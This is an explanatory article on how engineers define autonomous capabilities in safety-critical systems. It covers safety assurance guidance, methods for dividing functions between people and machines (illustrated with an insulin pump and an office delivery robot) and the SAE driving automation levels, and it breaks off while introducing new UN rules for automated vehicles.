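# Defining autonomous capabilities and the scope for human intervention in safety-critical systems

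## What is an autonomous capability?

An autonomous capability is a function or task that a system can carry out without direct human control, under stated conditions. Examples can include keeping a car in its lane on a motorway, adjusting the flow of insulin from a patient's pump, and carrying a parcel down an office corridor. Before anyone can show that such a system is safe, its designers have to write down which tasks it performs by itself and which they leave to people. Most later safety work starts from that list. The vocabulary comes from both systems engineering and safety engineering, and some of the terms are less settled than they appear.

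### Capabilities, components and requirements

A system is a set of parts that work together for some purpose. The parts may include people and procedures as well as equipment. A function is something the system does, such as measuring a distance or applying a brake. The usual starting point for defining "capability" is the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), an online reference work for systems engineers. SEBoK's *System Capability* (2025) defines it as the ability to execute a course of action, or achieve a desired effect, under a specified set of conditions. Because the conditions are part of the definition, a car that can steer itself on a dry motorway has a capability even if it can't steer itself in snow.

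Capabilities differ from components, which are the physical or software parts of a system. SEBoK's *Capability* includes a British Ministry of Defence definition under which a user defines a capability in operational terms, without referring to equipment. Kemp, Dahmann and Henshaw add in *Capability Engineering* that people, processes and information help to realise a capability alongside the equipment. "Travels between two rooms without hitting anyone" therefore describes a capability, while "scans the corridor with a laser" describes a component at work. The designers could replace the laser with a camera without changing the first description.

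A requirement is a testable statement of what the system must do. According to IEEE's *Capability Engineering*, a good capability statement specifies the effect, the system configuration that produces it, the level of performance and the conditions; engineers then break it down into functional requirements that they can assign to subsystems. One capability usually leads to many requirements. For example, if an excavator has the capability to dig by itself, one requirement might be that it must never exceed its maximum tilting angle while digging.

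### Automation and autonomy

"Autonomy" is harder to define. *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022), a vocabulary from the two main international standards bodies, defines a process or system as automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. It reserves "autonomy" for a system that can modify its intended domain of use or its goal without external intervention, control or oversight. By that definition, the lane-keeping car, the insulin pump and the delivery robot are automated, not autonomous, because people set their goals.

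Hardly anyone who works on machine safety uses the word so strictly. ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) defines autonomy as the ability to perform intended tasks based on current state and sensing, without human intervention. ISO adds in a note that the degree of autonomy can be evaluated for a particular application. BSI (2024), the British standards body, treats autonomy in a draft aviation vocabulary as a scale of human oversight and control. bidt, a Bavarian research institute for digital technology, compares several such definitions in its glossary entry *Autonomous systems* and notes that the ISO/IEC wording contradicts those in which people set the goal beforehand.

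The same entry also objects, more sharply, to the European Union's Machinery Regulation, which counts a mobile machine as autonomous only if it has a mode in which all its essential safety functions work without permanent interaction from an operator. Under this definition, a machine whose safety function failed would stop being autonomous, when it should instead count as unsafe. bidt is surely right, because engineers need to be able to call a task both autonomous and dangerous to describe what they are trying to prevent.

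It also remarks that "automated" properly describes an activity, such as driving, rather than the machine that performs it. This rule also works well for "autonomous". A single car may keep its lane autonomously except in fog, and depend on its driver to change lanes. Whether it is autonomous is therefore a question that usually has a useful answer for one task under one set of conditions, but not for the car as a whole.

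Newer autonomous machines are hard to assure more because of their setting than because they lack a driver. In *The Safety of Autonomy*, McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024) give the example of London's Docklands Light Railway, which has long operated without human control and has a good safety record, but physical barriers keep people off its tracks and a signalling system controls the traffic. An autonomous car or a factory robot that works beside people has no such protection. Its surroundings are complex and only partly observable, and people specify its objectives only in part.

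McDermid and colleagues describe an autonomous machine as working in a repeating cycle. It senses its environment, uses the readings to build a more abstract picture of what is there (a step they call "understanding"), decides what to do, and acts, which changes the environment and starts the cycle again. In an automatic medical device, classifying a patient's vital signs is part of understanding, and choosing whether to increase the medication is the decision. Leaving the dose unchanged is also a decision, and it can harm the patient by delaying treatment.

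### Safety terms and the SACE guidance

A system is safety-critical if its failure or misjudgement could injure or kill someone. A hazard is a condition or event that could lead to such harm. A safety requirement is a testable statement of what the system, or one of its parts, must do to keep the risk acceptable. A capability's operating domain is the set of places, conditions and surrounding objects its designers intend it for.

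*Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) adopts a common definition of a safety case from British defence standards, as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case for a robot can therefore cover only particular tasks in a particular kind of place.

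The SACE guidance is the most explicit published account of how to define autonomous capabilities for this purpose. Seven authors develop it through the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York. They first issued it in July 2022 and published version 1.1 in July 2026, mainly changing the final stage, on verification. They wrote it for safety engineers, the engineers who develop the system, and the reviewers and assessors who judge the result. It has no legal force. It assumes that the developer already runs an ordinary system safety process, and adds only what autonomy makes necessary. These additions consist of eight stages, divided into 31 activities, and each stage produces part of the safety case.

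Activity 1 is to define the autonomous capabilities. Its input is a concept definition, a high-level statement of what users need and what the system is for. Developers must document this definition and agree on it with those concerned, and it could take the form of a set of use cases. The output is a document that states the capabilities. Hawkins and colleagues explain how to produce it in barely a page, but they make several points about the word "autonomous" that a casual reader might miss.

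Autonomous capabilities are often only a subset of what a system can do. Some functions may always be manual, and others may be autonomous only part of the time, as with a car that drives itself only in motorway traffic jams. A capability may also be shared, so that the machine does part of the work and a person does the rest. Hawkins and colleagues expressly include systems in which a human monitors the machine and intervenes if necessary. They ask for shared capabilities to have clear limits and a clear separation of responsibilities.

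One example in the paper is a robot that delivers small packages around an office. It travels by itself but cannot load or unload packages, and it relies on a human operator to load them safely. The description doesn't specify who unloads them. Perhaps the recipient does. If so, the recipient is part of the robot's safe operation, probably without any training, and the description should have included that role.

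The gap matters because of how assurance treats a boundary. The Centre for Assuring Autonomy's *Defining system scope* puts the rule bluntly: whatever falls outside the definition of the system receives no consideration in the assurance process, and responsibility for it lies elsewhere. The Centre considers a clear boundary particularly important where humans and machines interact. (Under "practical guidance" on drawing one, the page has only the words "To be determined".)

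### Why the definition comes early

Designers of a conventional machine can tolerate some vagueness because a trained operator can handle events that nobody planned for. In *Defining an Effective Context for the Safe Operation of Autonomous Systems*, Osborne and Hawkins contrast this with systems whose designers cannot rely on human oversight to handle the unexpected. Those designers, they argue, must be more confident before operation begins that they understand the hazardous scenarios.

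McDermid and colleagues explain that human operators fill in details their instructions leave out. A person told to drive from York to London decides on the way which lane to take, how much room to give a cyclist, and what to do when a police officer waves traffic through a red light. When a machine takes over the driving, it has to make these decisions without the understanding of the world that people acquire as they grow up. The developers have to supply what is missing in advance, either by specifying the behaviour explicitly or by giving the machine some means of working it out.

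Designers cannot foresee everything. Hawkins and colleagues concede that an open environment such as an urban street has too many possible scenarios to specify exhaustively, and they ask designers to build in resilience against the ones nobody identified. One way designers can reduce the problem is to limit the system's capabilities. A delivery robot that does not load packages needs no arm, so nobody has to analyse how the arm might harm a person standing next to it. Some risk remains, because a badly loaded parcel can still fall off in the corridor, and preventing that now depends on the operator.

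The guidance is in some tension over human oversight. In discussing hazards, Hawkins and colleagues write that no human operator is available to deal with unanticipated situations during autonomous operation. Yet Activity 1 allows for capabilities that a human monitors, with a duty to intervene. Both statements can be true of different capabilities, so designers have to know which one applies before they decide how much they must foresee. If the capability definition leaves this open, the hazard analysts may count on a supervisor whom the operating company never thought it had to provide.

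An error at this stage also affects the later hazard analysis. In SACE, analysts take each operating scenario, find the points where the machine must make a decision, and work out what could follow from each available choice. The scenarios are those relevant to the listed capabilities, so if the designers leave an autonomous function off the list, it generates no scenarios and nobody examines its decisions. The ordinary safety process may still catch the problem, but SACE exists to supplement that process.

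It is odd, then, that the guidance contains no separate check on the list. Hawkins and colleagues require a validation report for the operating domain and another for the scenarios, but none for the capability definition. That definition enters the safety argument as context, meaning it is taken as given. Those concerned agree to the earlier concept definition, which offers some protection, but people can agree on what a robot is for and still overlook a task it will perform.

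### The context in which a system is safe

Defining the circumstances to which a safety claim applies takes more than a list of capabilities. Osborne and Hawkins distinguish three elements. The capabilities state what the machine can do autonomously. The operating domain covers the things it may have to interact with safely. The operating scenarios are the particular sets of actions and events through which it pursues its objectives. For the office robot, the capability might be travelling to a given room, the domain might be an office floor with its furniture, doors and staff, and a scenario might be the robot and a person approaching the same blind corner from opposite directions.

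They argue for treating the three together using the example of a driverless shuttle that runs between an airport terminal and its car parks. If the laser sensor at the front fails, an analyst who knows only about the sensor cannot tell how dangerous the failure is. The same fault may be a nuisance or lethal, depending on the combination of what the shuttle is doing, what surrounds it (other vehicles, pedestrians, heavy rain) and the situation that develops, such as a junction or a pedestrian crossing.

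Changing one element therefore means reviewing the others. Hawkins and colleagues expect designers to go back and forth between the capabilities and the operating domain, because each has to fit the other. They treat the safety of the system outside its defined context as a separate claim that needs its own argument. Osborne and Hawkins go further and propose a spiral in which designers review all three elements after every design decision. They applied it to delivery robots under development at York, and acknowledge that this is a single application and that the method is not yet integrated with safety engineering practice. The interdependence of the elements needs little experimental support, but it is still unclear whether the spiral is an efficient way to manage it.

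### What a capability definition should record

According to Osborne and Hawkins, the concept for the York robots was that anyone in the building could summon one and have it take a package to a chosen destination. Their initial model of the robots' capabilities consisted of generic functions: identifying objects, working out the robot's own position, planning a mission and a path, and changing speed and direction. Almost any mobile robot does these things. The list is a reasonable place to start a design, but a safety assessor, or the person holding the parcel, could not learn from it what this robot does and where its role ends.

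A definition needs at least four entries to do that. Hawkins and colleagues don't prescribe a layout, but they call for limits and separate responsibilities, which suggests something like the following. The entries are filled in for the office robot from the York descriptions, and they mark what its designers would still have to decide.

| Entry | The office delivery robot |
|---|---|
| Task | Come to the person who requests it and carry a small package to a chosen destination in the building |
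| Limits | No stairways or toilets; service for part of the working day; no loading or unloading |
| Who does what | The robot travels; a human operator loads; the designers must still name who unloads |
| Who is responsible when | Still to settle: the moment at which the operator's responsibility for the load ends, and who answers for a parcel that shifts on the way |

Osborne and Hawkins would also include among the limits any known design weaknesses, such as a cheap camera that works poorly in dim light. They also want the definition to state what information the machine passes to whoever monitors it, and how. This belongs with the division of work, because a person cannot reasonably answer for a situation that nothing has alerted them to.

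The last entry is the easiest to neglect because responsibility can change hands during the task. *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, the joint ISO and SAE vocabulary for automated driving, uses "role" to mean what the design expects of a person, which is not necessarily what the person does. A driver who stops watching the road while adaptive cruise control is running still has the role of driver. The operator who loads the office robot has a role in the same sense, so the entry records whose job the loading is but not how well the operator will do it.

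## How do designers decide which functions the machine performs?

A capability definition records which functions the machine performs and which people perform, but designers first have to decide how to divide them. SACE, by Hawkins and colleagues, doesn't explain how to make that decision, which engineers call function allocation. Engineers have argued about how to make it since 1951, and most of the later methods were developed in response to the faults of an earlier one.

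### Fitts's list and the leftovers

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues published a report on air navigation and traffic control that listed what people do better than machines and what machines do better than people. People were better at noticing faint sights and sounds, recognising patterns, improvising, recalling relevant facts after a long time, and exercising judgement. Machines were better at reacting quickly, applying force smoothly, repeating a routine task, calculating, and doing many things at once. A designer who uses these lists checks each function against them and assigns it to the person or the machine, whichever is better at it.

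According to *The ironies of human factors* (2025), Fitts's list became known as the MABA-MABA list, from the initials of "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Fitts called his field "human engineering", and his three main remedies for human workers' weaknesses were training, design and automation. Automation was therefore only one option, and if controllers misread a display, the designer could improve the display instead.

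The lists are quick to use and often give a sensible answer. For example, a small motor can press a syringe at a constant rate all night, which no person can do. But Mackeprang, Müller-Birn and Stauss (2019) object in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human—Computer Configurations* that the lists attach fixed sets of abilities to humans and machines. They argue that this led engineers to think about replacing one with the other, usually the human with the machine, when they could have combined the two. The lists also go out of date. Fitts listed pattern recognition as a human strength, but software now recognises many kinds of pattern better than people do.

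Another weakness is that the comparison is only relative. A machine may be better than a tired driver at spotting a child behind a parked car and still not be good enough to drive down that street. For a safety-critical function, designers need to know whether the human or the machine can perform it acceptably, and a list of who is better doesn't show this.

In practice, many designers didn't make the comparison. Mackeprang and colleagues write that the goal was often to automate as many functions as was technically possible. People got the rest, which tended to be events too rare or too strange for anyone to program. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) describes leaving the operator responsible for abnormal conditions as the "classic" approach, and researchers have since measured its effects on attention and skill. The obvious fault in this method is that designers assign functions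 to people without considering whether people would do them well.

Unlike the leftover approach, a design standard from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, requires designers to justify automating a function. They may do so only if it improves the system's performance without reducing people's involvement, situational awareness or performance. The FAA explains that designers often introduce automation to reduce workload and improve performance, but that it can instead distract people from their main task, add to their workload, or leave them bored or complacent. Taken literally, the rule would forbid the office delivery robot, whose purpose is to reduce human involvement in carrying parcels. It makes more sense in a control room or a cockpit, where a person will be present anyway.

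### Four stages and ten levels

Both Fitts's list and the leftover approach assign each function entirely to the human or to the machine. By the end of the 1990s, researchers were paying more attention to intermediate levels of automation. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes these levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they know what is happening when they have to act.

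Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, turned this idea into a design method. They divide the work into four stages:

1. Acquiring information, for example by taking a sensor reading.
2. Analysing it, which includes combining readings and predicting what will happen next.
3. Deciding, or selecting one action from the alternatives.
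4. Acting, or carrying out the selected action.

These stages resemble the cycle of sensing, understanding, deciding and acting that McDermid and colleagues use to describe an autonomous machine, except that here a person may do some or all of the work at any stage. A system can be highly automated at one stage and hardly at all at another. For instance, a weather radar gathers information automatically, but the pilot decides whether to turn.

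The designer then chooses how much to automate at each stage. The best-known scale for this has ten levels, and Sheridan first drew it up with William Verplank in the 1970s. The version that Mackeprang and colleagues reproduce runs roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Lists all the alternatives |
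| 3 | Narrows them to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, and always tells the person afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only on request |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it "decides" to |
| 10 | Decides and acts without any regard to the person |

The step from level 5 to level 6 matters a great deal for safety because it changes what happens when a person doesn't respond. The action is blocked at level 5 but goes ahead at level 6. A designer who expects the person to be asleep, busy or out of the room should therefore first ask what will happen at a given level if the person doesn't respond.

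The scale's wording fits decisions best, so the designer has to work out an equivalent for the other stages. At the first stage, a low level might mean that the machine only points a sensor where the person tells it to, while a high level might mean that it also filters the readings and hides most of them.

Once designers have a provisional level of automation for each stage, they evaluate it. The four primary criteria concern human performance: mental workload, situation awareness (how well the person understands what is happening and what will happen next), complacency (failing to check a machine because it usually works), and loss of skill. If a level does badly on these, the designers try another. They then apply secondary criteria, such as the reliability of the automation, the consequences of a wrong decision or action, the operating cost, and the ease of integrating the parts. Repeating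 these steps gives them an upper and a lower limit on the level of automation for each stage, and they still have to choose a level between the two.

"Secondary" is a poor label for the consequences of an error. In a safety-critical system, this criterion can immediately rule out a level of automation, however comfortable that level would be for the person, so it would be strange to leave it until last.

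### An insulin pump, stage by stage

The table applies the method to an automatic insulin pump worn at home by a person with type 1 diabetes, whose body makes almost no insulin. A sensor under the skin sends the pump a glucose reading every five minutes, and the pump may raise, lower, hold or stop the infusion. Insulin lowers blood glucose. Too much can leave the wearer confused or unconscious, while too little usually does harm more slowly, over many hours. The allocation only illustrates the method, and a real clinical design would need medical evidence for every row.

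| Stage | The pump | The wearer | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquire | Reads glucose every five minutes | Enters meals, exercise and illness | High for glucose, low for the rest |
| Analyse | Estimates how much insulin is still active and forecasts glucose | Can compare the forecast with a finger-prick test | High |
| Decide | Lowers, holds or stops by itself; raises by itself up to a fixed limit | Approves any raise above the limit | 7 or 8 within the limit, 5 above it |
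| Act | Drives the motor | Refills the pump, replaces the tubing, and can suspend delivery | High |

Workload rules out the lower levels for most decisions. A reading every five minutes means 288 decisions a day, and at level 5 the wearer would have to approve each one, including about a hundred during the night. Level 6 would only require the wearer to veto bad decisions, but a sleeping wearer can't do that. The pump therefore has to make routine decisions by itself.

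The four possible decisions should be treated differently, however. If the pump wrongly raises the infusion, nobody can remove the insulin, and it keeps working for several hours. If the pump wrongly stops for half an hour, it can usually start again with little harm, although a stop of several hours could be dangerous. These differences are a reason to require approval for a large increase but not for a short stop, and to have the pump sound an alarm if a stop lasts too long.

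If the wearer needs a much larger dose at night but sleeps through the pump's request, the pump gives no extra insulin, and glucose stays high until somebody wakes up. The designers have to decide that this is better than letting the pump give a large dose based on a sensor reading that may be wrong. Perhaps it is, but they should write the decision down, because it affects the wearer's health.

Holding the infusion is the easiest decision to overlook because nothing visible happens. At level 7, the pump would report every hold, and the wearer would soon ignore the messages. Level 8, where the wearer can look up past decisions, seems better for an ordinary hold. But if the pump is holding because it has lost contact with the sensor, the wearer needs to know at once.

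So a single stage can contain levels 5, 7 and 8, depending on which option the pump selects and why. Designers who record only one level for "deciding" will lose this variation. Standards for cars and ships lose even more detail because they usually assign one level to a whole feature or vessel.

### The objection that automation changes the work

Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, rejected the whole approach because they argue that such methods rest on substitution, the idea that a machine can take over a piece of human work without changing the rest. In their view, a quantitative division of "who does what" fails because the real effects of automation are qualitative. Automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines. They propose that designers ask instead how to make people and machines "get along together".

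Without an insulin pump, a person with diabetes measures glucose, works out doses and injects them. With the pump, they make fewer decisions about doses but take on new jobs, such as replacing sensors, charging batteries, describing meals in a form the software accepts and judging whether an alarm is real. A designer who only divides the original tasks between the pump and its wearer will miss these new jobs.

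The objection weakens Fitts's list more than it weakens the four-stage model. Parasuraman and colleagues had already written in 2000 that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they made human performance their primary criterion for that reason. In 2008 the same three researchers replied that Dekker and Woods had misdescribed the model. They also defended concepts such as workload and situation awareness, arguing that researchers could measure them and had done so many times.

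The four-stage framework also has a practical defence. Mackeprang and colleagues needed a method for designing software, so they reviewed the alternatives (including Dekker and Woods) and concluded that only this framework gave designers clear guidance. "How do we make them get along?" is a good question, but the pump's designers can't use it alone to decide whether to require approval for a large dose.

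The critics are still right that the four stages are a poor guide to what a person's tasks will be, because the stages describe the function that the designer is automating and not the work it creates for people. Workload and awareness show how well a person copes with an allocation only once somebody has described those tasks. Designers therefore need to watch people use a prototype, or at least write out a day in the wearer's life, before they can apply these criteria properly. People may also give the ten levels more authority than they deserve. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that the published descriptions had been taken more seriously than expected.

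Some later work avoids this dispute by testing the finished allocation, whatever method produced it. Pritchett, Kim and Feigh took this approach in 2014, in research on how pilots and cockpit automation divide their work. They ask whether each party can perform each of its functions individually and all of them together. The allocation must also require only reasonable teamwork and hold up as the work changes. They also expect it to come from a deliberate decision, a requirement that the leftover approach fails by definition.

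The second of these tests is easy to forget. The wearer can enter a meal, answer an alarm and replace a blocked tube, but perhaps not all three while driving. Pritchett and colleagues also look for mismatches between responsibility and authority. There is such a mismatch if the pump's instructions make the wearer responsible for avoiding low glucose, but the wearer cannot stop the pump from raising the dose.

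### Coactive design

Coactive design, which Johnson and colleagues set out in 2014, is a more direct answer to the substitution critique. The designer looks for interdependence, the points at which one party's work relies on the other's. Even when one party is the main performer of a function, it may still depend on the other's help.

The designer breaks the activity into functions. For each function, the designer rates every party twice, first on performing it and then on supporting whoever else performs it. Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) give the ratings, which are normally shown as colours.

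| Rating | As performer | As supporter |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Can do it without help | Help would make it more efficient |
| Yellow | Can do it, but not with complete reliability | Help would make it more reliable |
| Orange | Can do part of it and needs support | Help is necessary |
| Red | Cannot do it | Cannot help |

Baber and colleagues remark that this follows Fitts in a sense, since the designer still judges what each party can do. The right-hand column is the important addition. If a performer is yellow and somebody else could make the function more reliable, the designer has found a place where cooperation might improve safety. If the performer is orange and every possible supporter is red, nobody can do the job and the design has to change.

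Where one party relies on another, the designer applies three tests. Observability means each party can see what it needs to know about the other's state and the task. Predictability means each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them. Directability means one party can influence what the other does. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) had already argued that joint activity depends on the participants being able to predict one another. Feltovich and his co-author Bradshaw later worked on coactive design.

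For the insulin pump, an analysis of interdependence produces much of the same basic division of functions as Fitts's list but leads to a different design. This comparison is again an illustration.

| Function | Fitts's list | Interdependence analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Measure glucose | The pump, because the task is repetitive | The pump, with a check by the wearer when a reading looks wrong |
| Account for a meal | The wearer, who knows what is on the plate | The wearer, with a prompt from the pump after an unexplained rise |
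| Correct low glucose | The pump, because it reacts quickly | Possibly both at once, so each needs to know what the other has done |
| Deliver the insulin | The pump | The pump, although the wearer may be the first to notice a leak |

Lying on a glucose sensor can make it read falsely low. Fitts's list simply assigns measurement to the machine. Coactive design rates the insulin pump as a yellow performer, because its readings aren't completely reliable, and the wearer as a yellow supporter, because a finger-prick test could catch the error. For that support to work, the wearer must be able to see the reading (observability) and tell the pump to resume insulin delivery if the reading is false (directability). A designer using only Fitts's list would have had no reason to write these requirements for the display and controls.

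But the error is most likely at night, when the wearer is lying down and asleep. Baber and colleagues count availability as part of capability: a party that is somewhere else or already busy can't perform the function, however skilled it is. The wearer is therefore a yellow supporter by day and a red one by night, unless an alarm wakes them. The designers could add a second sensor, wake the wearer, or limit how long low readings alone can stop the pump. Each option has drawbacks. For example, wearers will probably switch off an alarm that wakes them for a false reading every few nights.

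The third row of the table shows a problem that a list of owners can hide. When glucose is low, the pump may stop the infusion while the wearer eats something sugary. Either correction might be enough alone, but together they can push glucose too high, and the pump may then respond by raising the dose. Fitts's list assigns the correction to one party, so the designer has no reason to consider that the other might act as well. Even if the list assigns it to the pump, the wearer will eat because low glucose feels awful.

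Coactive design takes more work. The four functions here need sixteen ratings, two for each party on each function, and a real pump has far more functions. The result also depends on how finely the designer divides the functions. Mackeprang and colleagues describe the same difficulty in their own method, where a model that is too abstract hides possible allocations and one that is too detailed produces more than anyone can evaluate. For the pump, a designer could reasonably use the four stages to make a first division and then analyse interdependence wherever an error could injure the wearer.

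### Fixed and dynamic allocation

The allocations described so far stay the same while the system runs. In a dynamic allocation, a function can move between the machine and a person during operation. A very simple example is the rule that sends a large dose to the wearer for approval. The designers set the rule in advance, but who makes each decision depends on the size of the dose.

Designers can divide the work by case, so that either the machine or a person handles each case from beginning to end. The air traffic control centre at Maastricht has been developing a system in which automation would handle simple, routine flights and controllers would handle the complex ones. This avoids dividing a single flight into stages. But someone must now decide whether each flight is simple, and designers have to assign that function to the machine or a person too.

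Designers can also have the machine take over work when the person is struggling. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, studied how a machine could detect this by classifying an operator's mental workload from combined physiological and behavioural data. The system could then adjust its assistance. The type of function also seems to matter. In air traffic control experiments, people adapted better when adaptive automation gathered information or carried out actions than when it took over analysis or decisions.

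Baber and colleagues propose basing the changes on trust, which they divide into capability, predictability and integrity. Integrity means that a team member respects the goals and constraints of the mission even when its own goals conflict with them. If the most capable member scores low on the other two, the function might go to the next most suitable member. They also suggest treating an allocation as a kind of contract between the party that performs a function and those it affects.

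The researchers explored the idea with four simulated agents in a maze: a leader, a token collector, a gate user and a neutral helper. The combined trust score rose and fell during the mission, as they had expected. The simulation shows that software can run the scheme, but it is weak evidence that the scheme would make a real team safer. No people took part, the researchers assigned the capability scores from their own assumptions, and they report no comparison with a fixed allocation.

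The scoring converts the four colours into numbers from 3 to 0 and adds them up for each agent, but these totals hide the differences that an allocation depends on. As performers, the collector and the neutral helper both score 9, yet only the collector can gather tokens and only the neutral helper can assist its teammates without support. Designers of a safety-critical system should read such a table row by row, because a high score on one function can't compensate for a red on another.

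Dynamic allocation makes a system harder to assure. If five functions can each move between two parties, there are 32 possible allocations. Safety analysts have to consider all of them, or show that some can't occur. They also have to examine each handover, when both parties might believe that the other has the function. A fixed allocation fits more easily with the clear separation of responsibilities that SACE requires. Dynamic allocation is worthwhile mainly when no fixed allocation would work at all times, for example when a wearer can support the machine well at noon but not at all at three in the morning.

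### Systems that learn

All of these methods rely on a judgement about what the machine can do, and for a system that learns from data, that judgement may soon be out of date. Retraining can improve the pump's forecasts in general but make them worse for an unusual wearer. A software update could change the pump's entry on Fitts's list, its reliability under the four-stage model and its colours under coactive design.

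Researchers haven't settled how to divide roles between people and machines. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (Chen, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how people work with AI-driven systems, still lists role allocation among the field's key challenges. It also discusses an earlier review of 76 studies of people working with autonomous systems, which found that most took place in laboratories and had limited relevance to real settings. An allocation that works for volunteers in an hour-long experiment may not work for someone who has worn a pump for three years.

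Designers can still adapt the older methods to software that uses AI, as Mackeprang and colleagues did with the four-stage framework. They define several configurations instead of a single level of automation, choose measures for both the software's output and the human effort, and compare the results. They expect designers to recalibrate for each new use, because the context and requirements change. They applied the method to a tool that extracts information from written ideas, where a mistake wastes someone's time. Designers of a pump couldn't test configurations on wearers so freely. They should still state the software version and conditions for which they evaluated an allocation, and repeat the evaluation when either changes.

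A pump that keeps learning while somebody wears it is a harder case. SACE covers only the assurance work that developers do before deployment, so they would need further arrangements for what the pump learns afterwards. Learning can also make the pump less predictable to the wearer. Suppose the wearer goes running every Tuesday and has learned to eat a snack first. After some weeks, the pump starts to lower the infusion before the Tuesday run. Its forecast has improved, but the wearer doesn't know about the change, eats the snack as usual and ends up with high glucose. One remedy is to let the pump learn at the analysis stage while keeping the limits on its decisions fixed, and to have it alert the wearer when its usual behaviour is about to change.

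## What do autonomy levels and safety rules fix in advance?

The designers of the insulin pump could set a different level of automation for almost every decision. Designers of cars, ships and aircraft have less freedom, because standards bodies and regulators have already decided part of how work is divided between person and machine. Some of their schemes only provide a shared vocabulary, while others have legal force or soon will. Most assign duties to the person or the machine, but leave designers to state what the machine can do and where.

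### The SAE levels of driving automation

The best-known scheme is SAE J3016, the joint ISO and SAE vocabulary for automated driving. It has six levels, from 0 to 5. A level applies to a feature, such as a motorway pilot, while that feature is switched on, so one car can offer features at several levels.

The levels are based on the dynamic driving task. *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a summary by the vehicle regulation website GlobalAutoRegs of draft guidance on the UN's new driving rules, defines this task as "the real-time operational and tactical functions required to operate the vehicle". Operational functions include steering and braking, and tactical ones include choosing when to overtake. Deciding where to go is neither, so planning its own route does not raise a car's level.

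An engineer finds a feature's level by going through the driving task part by part, beginning with steering and speed. A feature that controls neither for a sustained period is at level 0. Automatic emergency braking is at this level because it acts only for a moment. A feature that controls one of the two is at level 1, and a feature that controls both together is at level 2 or higher.

The engineer then asks who monitors the road and responds to what appears on it. If the driver does, the feature is level 2 at most, however well it steers. If the feature does, it performs the entire driving task, and J3016 calls the hardware and software behind it an automated driving system (ADS). Only levels 3, 4 and 5 count as an ADS, according to *The Road to Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), a guide by the law firm Hogan Lovells.

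Levels 3, 4 and 5 differ in their fallback and operating domain. At level 3, a person must be ready to respond when the system issues a request to intervene. At level 4, the system brings the vehicle to safety without human help. Level 5 differs from level 4 only in having no special limits on its operating domain, so the feature works wherever and whenever a competent person could drive.

| Level | Steering and speed | Monitoring and responding | Fallback | Operating domain |
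|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver does one, feature does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 2 | Feature | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3 | Feature | Feature | A person who is ready to respond | Limited |
| 4 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Limited |
| 5 | Feature | Feature | Feature | Unlimited |

Suppose a car is following its lane on a motorway when a mattress falls off the lorry ahead. With a level 2 feature, the driver is supposed to see the mattress and brake. With a level 3 feature, the driver may be reading, and the car has to respond to the mattress, though it may prompt the driver to take over if a sensor then fails. With a level 4 feature, the driver can sleep through both the mattress and the sensor failure. The car might have the same cameras and motors in all three cases, but the levels differ in what the manufacturer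 has undertaken that the car will do, and therefore in what the driver may stop doing.

Levels 2 and 3 also fall under different laws. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), covers driver-assistance systems, which it treats as level 2. Systems that let the driver stop watching the road need other rules, and until recently the UN had these only for particular cases such as automated lane keeping.

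### What a level leaves out

Critics object that a level labels a feature without specifying its capabilities. A shuttle that drives around a fenced car park at walking pace can be at level 4, and so can a taxi that drives through a city centre at night. Engineers who knew only the level couldn't work out whether a vehicle has to recognise a cyclist's hand signal, what its top speed is, or whether it can reverse.

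The level numbers also don't rank features by capability. A level 3 feature that handles dense motorway traffic may need better perception than the level 4 shuttle in its car park. Raising a feature's level may make the machine's task easier if the designers also shrink the operating domain.

J3016 presents its levels as descriptive. They were designed to assign roles to the user and the system, not to describe capabilities, so that engineers, lawyers and drivers can agree on who is supposed to do what. A feature's level records the manufacturer's intention for it, and J3016 contains no test for measuring that level.

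This is a good defence of the standard, but it also supports the critics' practical point. A capability definition needs four entries. A level supplies a large part of one, the division of work, and some of another, who is responsible when the feature fails. It does not specify the task, or the limits beyond the fact that they exist, so designers who write "level 4" in a capability definition still have most of it to write.

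A level is a coarse description, even of roles. A driverless taxi may depend on control-room staff to tell it how to get past a blocked junction. J3016 names such remote roles, but a feature's level doesn't show whether it relies on them. The level also depends on the manufacturer's intention, so a manufacturer can keep a very capable feature at level 2 by leaving the driver in charge of monitoring. Level 2 then describes the driver's role correctly, but experiments are needed to show whether drivers can perform it.

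### Two UN driving rules and their legal status

On 24 June 2026 the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, where governments agree on common technical rules, approved two parallel texts on automated driving systems: UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26 (GTR 26). Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), the safety researcher Siddartha Khastgir describes the approach as technology-neutral and "use-case agnostic", so the same requirements apply to a taxi and a motorway lorry.

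There are two texts because countries check vehicles differently. Regulation 185 belongs to a 1958 agreement under which one country's authority approves a vehicle type and other countries recognise the approval. GTR 26 belongs to a 1998 agreement that also suits countries that don't issue such approvals, including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

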